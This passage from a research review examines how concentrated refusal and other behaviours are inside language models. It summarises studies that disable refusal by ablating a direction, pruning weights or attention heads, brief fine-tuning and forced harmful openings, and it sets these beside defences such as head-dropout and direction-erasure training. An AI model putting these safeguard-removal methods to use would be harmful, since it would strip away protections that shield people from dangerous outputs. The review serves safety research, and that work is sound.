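| Refusing harmful requests | One direction | Ablation at every layer | Stock refusals fell from 95 to 1% in Llama-3 8B |
| Refusing harmful requests | Ten attention heads | Ablation | Refusals fell from 33 to 8 out of 33 in Phi-4-mini |
| Admitting ignorance | One feature | Addition | All 30 wrong answers began like refusals; about 30% became refusals |
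| Confabulating | 32,768 features | Search only | No matching feature found |
| Giving in to objections | One direction | Ablation at every layer | Fell by about a quarter in one model and not at all in another |
| Agent traits such as autonomy | Five directions | Addition | All moved behaviour along one axis |
| Emergent misalignment | One direction | Ablation after training | Fell by 71% |
| Emergent misalignment | Small subspace | Ablation after training | Fell by 36% |
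| Emergent misalignment | Five attention heads | Replacement | Fell by 41 to 75% |
| Truthfulness | One direction per domain | Addition | Mostly a slight improvement |
| Judging sentiment | One direction | Ablation | Lost 76% of above-chance accuracy |
| Judging sentiment | Seven-dimensional emotion subspace | Ablation at one layer | Lost 4 to 26% of above-chance accuracy |
| Recalling a fact | Direction of the answer's token | Ablation | Lost 99 of 116 answers |
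| Continuing a repeated sequence | Two-dimensional subspace | Ablation | Lost 82 to 96% of the ability |

Whether a behaviour is localised does not depend on whether it matters for safety. Judging sentiment and continuing a repeated sequence both depend heavily on one or two dimensions, though neither is related to safety. Giving in to objections and emergent misalignment, which do matter for safety, partly persist when their best-known directions are removed.

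The distinction between simple decisions and complex skills fits the results somewhat better, but it also has exceptions. Keeping or abandoning an answer is about as simple a choice as refusing, yet ablation hardly affected it. There is also little evidence about complex skills, because none of these experiments ablated a direction for a skill such as planning or writing a program.

In the most localised behaviours, the model also seems to do much the same thing whatever the prompt is about. Most refusals open with the same few words, a sentiment judgement ends in one of two labels, and continuing a sequence is the same copying operation every time. Recalled facts and confabulations differ from one question to the next, so no single direction could supply them all. Labunets's finding that refusals with more varied openings occupy more dimensions is consistent with this pattern. Refusal on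 instruction fits it less well, because it uses similar words but five directions failed to control it. A poor search may explain that failure.

This pattern comes from comparing different models, directions and methods, so it is only a hypothesis. Testing it would require finding the best direction for each behaviour in one model, then comparing the effect of erasing that direction at every layer with the effect of erasing random directions that remove just as much.

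## Why might safety behaviours be less redundant than others?

Refusal of harmful requests usually fails when one direction is removed, but it is not clear that safety behaviours in general lack redundancy. Emergent misalignment and giving in to objections both partly persist when their best-known directions are removed. There are four main explanations for why refusal seems less redundant. Safety training may make only small, late changes to a model. The first few words of a response may determine whether the model refuses. Training may not favour the development of a backup mechanism. Finally, the usual research methods may make refusal look more concentrated than it is.

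### Safety training comes late and changes little

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text and produces a base model. Developers then train the base model to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. If refusal is a small addition from this later stage, it should depend on few of the model's weights, and base models should lack it.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tested the first prediction on two Llama-2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight matters for refusing harmful requests and for giving ordinary answers, then selected the weights that matter only for refusing. When they removed those weights from the 7-billion-parameter model, fewer than 3 per cent of its total, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from zero to over 90 per cent. Its average accuracy on six general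 tests fell from 58 per cent but stayed above 50 per cent.

Refusal uses more than that 3 per cent, because the selection leaves out any weight that also matters for ordinary answers. When the researchers removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, including those with other uses, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent. Refusal therefore shares important weights with the model's general abilities, and only the set of weights used for refusal alone is small.

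Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on just 50 harmless examples made it answer 91 per cent of harmful requests. Freezing nearly half of its weights, chosen for their importance to safety, did not change that figure. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

To see what safety training changes, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained a small transformer on an artificial language and checked several results on Llama models. Each instruction combines a task with an object, and whether it is unsafe depends on the combination, as with designing a bicycle and designing a bomb. Safety training changed the MLP weights only slightly, and the change strongly affected unsafe inputs but hardly affected safe ones. The researchers could also turn refusal up or down by replacing the original weights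 W with

W + αΔW

where ΔW is the change that safety training made. Setting α to 0 undoes the training, 1 reproduces it, and values above 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs.

As safety training progressed, one direction came to account for nearly 62 per cent of the variance in activations on unsafe inputs, compared with 12 per cent on safe ones. This is consistent with safety training making a small, specialised addition to the model. But every refusal in the artificial language is the same single token, so the variance could also be concentrated in one direction because the training target was so uniform.

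If safety behaviours are less redundant because models learn them late, other behaviours learned late should be concentrated too. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to search for small sets of heads and neurons that carry a behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 3 per cent of heads and 0.8 per cent of neurons raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0.8 to 96.9 per cent. They then ran the search on behaviours they had planted by fine-tuning. One of these, misclassifying news stories rewritten as poetry, is unrelated to safety. Removing 0.14 per cent of neurons reduced the rate of these errors from 100 to 15 per cent.

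Behaviours added late in training may therefore be concentrated whether or not they concern safety. The evidence is limited, though, because the planted behaviours are simple as well as late, the search favours small sets, and the comparison includes no skill from pretraining. Yu and colleagues also report that about 1 per cent of the Llama model is enough to keep it safe. Their evidence is that this fragment gave no unsafe answers, but a fragment that can't write coherent text would also give none.

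Experiments that transplant weights give less clear results. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from two safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested the hybrids on three sets of 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

| Weights copied | Refusals out of 30, Qwen-based pair | Refusals out of 30, Llama pair |
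|---|---|---|
| All attention layers | 2 to 10 | 0 to 5 |
| All MLP layers | 17 to 27 | 4 to 21 |
| Five consecutive whole layers | 1 to 11 | 0 to 1 |

MLP weights restored far more refusals than attention weights, perhaps partly because these models have several times as many MLP weights. A block of four MLP layers about a third of the way through the network was the most useful single block in every search. But in the Llama pair, no group of five consecutive layers restored more than one refusal, and adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusals. The changes from safety training in that pair seem to be spread over many layers that have to work together, even if they all feed one direction.

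Base models refuse some harmful requests, contrary to the prediction that they lack refusal. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48 per cent on average. Their chat versions refused 90 per cent. Both groups refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests. Erasing the refusal direction also almost eliminated refusal in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, so chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

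These two base models may have learned indirectly from chat assistants, because they were pretrained after ChatGPT's refusals had spread across the web. Commenters added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen's developers had used synthetic text and instruction examples for the next version and perhaps for this one.

LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because its web data predate ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, though often curtly or by claiming not to understand, and erasing a direction did not stop these refusals. Erasing a direction did stop refusals in Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1. So in this family, refusal existed before chat training but seems to have become concentrated in a single direction during it. However, LLaMA 1 is a weak model, and erasing a better-chosen direction might have stopped its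 refusals.

If Qwen and Gemma learned to refuse in pretraining, refusal can depend on one direction without being a late addition. Like Vicuna, they may have been trained on the stock refusals of chat assistants, which suggests that the form of the refusals matters more than when the model learns them.

### Refusal happens in the first few words

A model either refuses or complies, so a single number is enough to represent the choice. If the model makes that choice at the start of its reply, safety training should mostly affect the first few words, and changing those words should change the rest of the reply.

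Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2 7B Chat began its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 per cent of the time. They also compared chat models with their base models by measuring how much their next-token probabilities differed at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was far larger in the first few tokens than later.

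Starting the reply with a refusal was also nearly enough to make a base model safe. The Llama-2 base model normally gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the instructions, but only to 2 per cent when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For a Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85 to 1 per cent. When chat models had to continue from the first few tokens of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful replies rose from almost zero to more than 50 per cent.

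Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful reply. Reinforcement learning doesn't produce such examples either, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it isn't penalised for what it would do there.

Later work shows that training can reduce this shallowness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages made models suppress unsafe tokens more strongly throughout a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its measure of suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 after standard training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, although they show up well only when researchers insert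 the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A model that has begun to comply therefore fails to use information that could lead it to refuse.

None of this explains why refusal depends on one direction. The reason may be that refusals begin in similar ways, which is also how Labunets explained why refusal is concentrated in few dimensions. In the same small OLMo model, the training signal from the first token of the refusals accounts for the refusal direction.

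Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. They trained three chat models on longer refusals that begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then give an ethical reason. They computed new refusal directions for the retrained models, removed the one that most reduced refusal while leaving the text reasonably coherent, and measured how many of 550 harmful questions the models still refused.

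| Model | Original, direction removed | Retrained, direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The effect is large, but some of the replies counted as refusals may not be refusals. An automatic judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a reply that gave the neutral overview without declining would probably be classified as safe. The ablation also did more damage to the retrained models. It made 11 per cent of the retrained Llama-2's replies incoherent and lowered its MMLU score by about 5 points, whereas ablating the original model left its replies coherent and lowered its score by less than a point. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the rest of the network.

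Another experiment separates where a refusal occurs in a response from whether it depends on a direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, retrained Llama-3 8B in several ways. In one, based on the method of Qi's team, the model practised refusing after a harmful opening. In another, it practised refusing while the researchers erased its refusal direction at random layers and tokens. The table shows how often each version gave harmful answers.

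| Additional training | After a forced harmful opening | After directional ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Refusals with the direction erased at random | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both kinds of practice | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Learning to refuse later in a reply hardly helped against ablation, and learning to refuse without the direction didn't help at all against a forced opening. Depending on the first few words of a reply and depending on one direction are therefore separate weaknesses, even if the same training data cause both. This also suggests that longer refusals may have helped because their openings vary with the topic, not because the refusal comes later.

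The evidence is mixed on whether a yes-or-no choice needs only one variable. Kazei's finding that a single feature controls how a small model begins an admission of ignorance fits this idea. Giving in to objections fits it less well, and so does refusal on instruction, which five directions failed to control even though it is also a yes-or-no choice. Even if one variable is enough to represent a choice, a network could still keep several copies of that variable.

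### Training does not reward a backup

A model that refuses reliably during training gains nothing from a second way of refusing. On this view, refusal lacks backups because the network never had to refuse without its main mechanism. A model that had to do so during training should develop backups.

The experiment in the table above is one test of this prediction. Xie's team erased the direction with a set probability during training, so the model had to learn another way to refuse. They then tried to disable refusal with the original model's direction and with a new one computed from the retrained model. In Llama-3 8B, the first produced harmful answers to 0.4 per cent of requests and the second to 0.2 per cent. In Gemma 7B, the rates were 1.3 and 0.0 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent before retraining.

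In Llama-2 7B, by contrast, the original direction no longer had any effect, but the new one still produced harmful answers to 36.9 per cent of requests, down from 90.4 per cent. Some of the model's refusal seems to have moved to another direction rather than gained a backup. The same may have happened in the other two models if the difference in means failed to find the direction refusal moved to.

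The damage during training also had to be frequent and specific. In another series of runs on Llama-3 8B, ablation still produced harmful answers to 73.5 per cent of requests when the probability of erasure during training was 0.3, but only 3.3 per cent when it was 0.5. Training against more general disturbances to the residual stream (latent adversarial training) left the figure at 91 per cent. Raising the erasure probability to 1 removed the remaining weakness, but the model then refused 49.5 per cent of harmless test requests, up from 28.5 per cent at 0.5. Training a model to refuse without its usual signal may therefore make it refuse more indiscriminately.

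Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to create redundancy among components instead of directions. They first ranked the attention heads of four chat models by how much each wrote along the refusal direction on a given prompt, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Switching off a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. With 50 of its 1,024 heads switched off, for example, Llama-3 8B gave a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused.

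The team then retrained the models to refuse 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off each head half of the time. They left all heads on for harmless instructions. When they repeated the ablation, harmful answers increased much more gradually as they removed more heads. The retrained models also resisted jailbreaks better.

| Model | Harmful answers under four jailbreak methods, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
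|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 38 to 100% | 0 to 1% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama-3 8B | 74 to 100% | 0 to 1% | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen 7B | 81 to 100% | 0 to 2% | 54% | 54% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75 to 100% | 1 to 21% | 15% | 13% |

The rates for harmless requests are so high because the requests come from a test designed to provoke mistaken refusals. Since those rates barely changed, the models did not become safer by refusing everything. The jailbreak comparison is with the original models, so extra practice at refusing could account for some of the improvement. But in Xie's results, ordinary refusal practice raised the success rate of one kind of jailbreak on Llama-3 8B from 24 to 62 per cent, which is some reason to doubt that it accounts for most of the improvement.

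It is harder to say whether the heads became backups for one another, because the ranking measures only what a head writes along the refusal direction. If retraining had moved refusal to heads that write along other directions, the ranking would miss them and harmful answers would again increase slowly. If more heads now write along the same direction, erasing that direction could still disable refusal. Huang's retraining protects against the loss of heads and Xie's against the loss of a direction, and a model could have either protection without the other.

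The lack of a reward for backups can't by itself explain why refusal differs from other behaviours. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately reward backups for recalling facts either, but McGrath's team found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Pretraining may create overlapping mechanisms as a side effect because the same knowledge appears in many contexts, while a short course of safety training on similar examples may not. The explanation would then depend on how late safety training comes and how uniform its examples are.

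### The method may favour one direction

A difference in means is always a single vector, however many mechanisms contribute to it. Joad and colleagues say they use interventions to test whether such directions are relevant, not to establish that refusal works through them.

Erasing the difference in means could also make refusal look as if it has no backup when it does. Suppose a model has two separate refusal signals and refuses if either reaches 2. Plainly harmful prompts give (3, 3) and harmless ones give (0, 0). On a harmful prompt, removing the first signal leaves (0, 3) and removing the second leaves (3, 0), so the model still refuses and each signal backs up the other. But because the prompts always activate both signals together, the difference in means points along the diagonal. Erasing that one direction from (3, 3) leaves (0, 0), so it disables both signals.

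This account predicts that ablation will work less well on prompts that activate the signals unequally. A prompt that produces activations of (4, 0) still has (2, −2) after the same ablation, so the model still refuses. In practice, ablating one direction works across requests as different as fraud, malware and harassment, and two unrelated signals would probably not keep the same proportions across all of them. Signals that respond to harm in general might, however, and the usual test sets contain few borderline requests that could activate them unequally.

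The choice of direction can also make a model look more robust than it is. Xie's team tested a defence called Circuit Breaker, which disrupts a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. The defended Llama-3 8B gave harmful answers to only 1.2 per cent of requests when the researchers used a direction computed from the defended model, but to 48 per cent when they used the original model's direction. The defence had kept the method from finding the original direction, but the model still depended on it.

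Setting the value along a direction to zero can disturb harmless requests and may also fail to stop refusal. According to *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), this is a risk in Llama-3 8B, where the values for harmless requests are away from zero, but less of a risk in a small Gemma model, where they are close to zero.

These problems affect how concentrated refusal appears, but they can't create the effect of ablating the refusal direction, which is much larger than the effect of ablating random directions. The finding also doesn't depend on one way of choosing a direction. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent work too, and in most models they cause refusal slightly more reliably than the difference in means does.

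This criticism applies much more strongly to the comparison with *other* behaviours. Many teams have searched for refusal directions, often testing dozens of candidates and keeping the best, whereas the evidence on giving in to objections comes from one recipe and ablations in only two models. When researchers erased directions for sentiment and for continuing a repeated sequence, they found heavy dependence on those directions too. Refusal may therefore look more unusual than it is because few other behaviours have been studied as closely.

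### Telling the explanations apart

The first three explanations are compatible and probably work together: developers add refusal late in training, use examples that begin alike, and never train the model to refuse when its main refusal signal is missing. The methods could also be biased, in which case there would be less of a difference in redundancy to explain.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training copies of one model from scratch, on pretraining data without assistant-style refusals. The copies would differ in whether they learn to refuse during pretraining or afterwards, whether their refusals all open in a similar way, and whether training sometimes erases the main refusal direction. Each copy would also learn a harmless habit on the same schedule, such as answering questions about cooking in verse. The experimenters would then search equally hard for the best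 direction for each behaviour and compare the effects of erasing those directions.

| Explanation | Result that would support it | What it implies about localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Late, small changes | Refusal learned during pretraining is harder to ablate | It depends on the order of training |
| Uniform openings | Refusal with varied openings is harder to ablate | It depends on how developers write examples |
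| No reward for a backup | Refusal is harder to ablate if training sometimes erased its direction | It will last until developers train against it |
| Bias in the methods | The harmless habit is as easy to ablate as refusal | It is not special to refusal |

Labunets's experiment supports the role of uniform openings in one small model, and Xie's suggests that training can make refusal survive the loss of a direction. Lateness has the weakest support as a separate cause, because of the Qwen and Gemma base models.

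Xie's retrained Llama-3 8B still makes a yes-or-no choice about whether to refuse, but it continues to refuse when either the old direction or the newly computed one is removed. Such a choice therefore doesn't have to depend on a single variable, so localisation need not be permanent.
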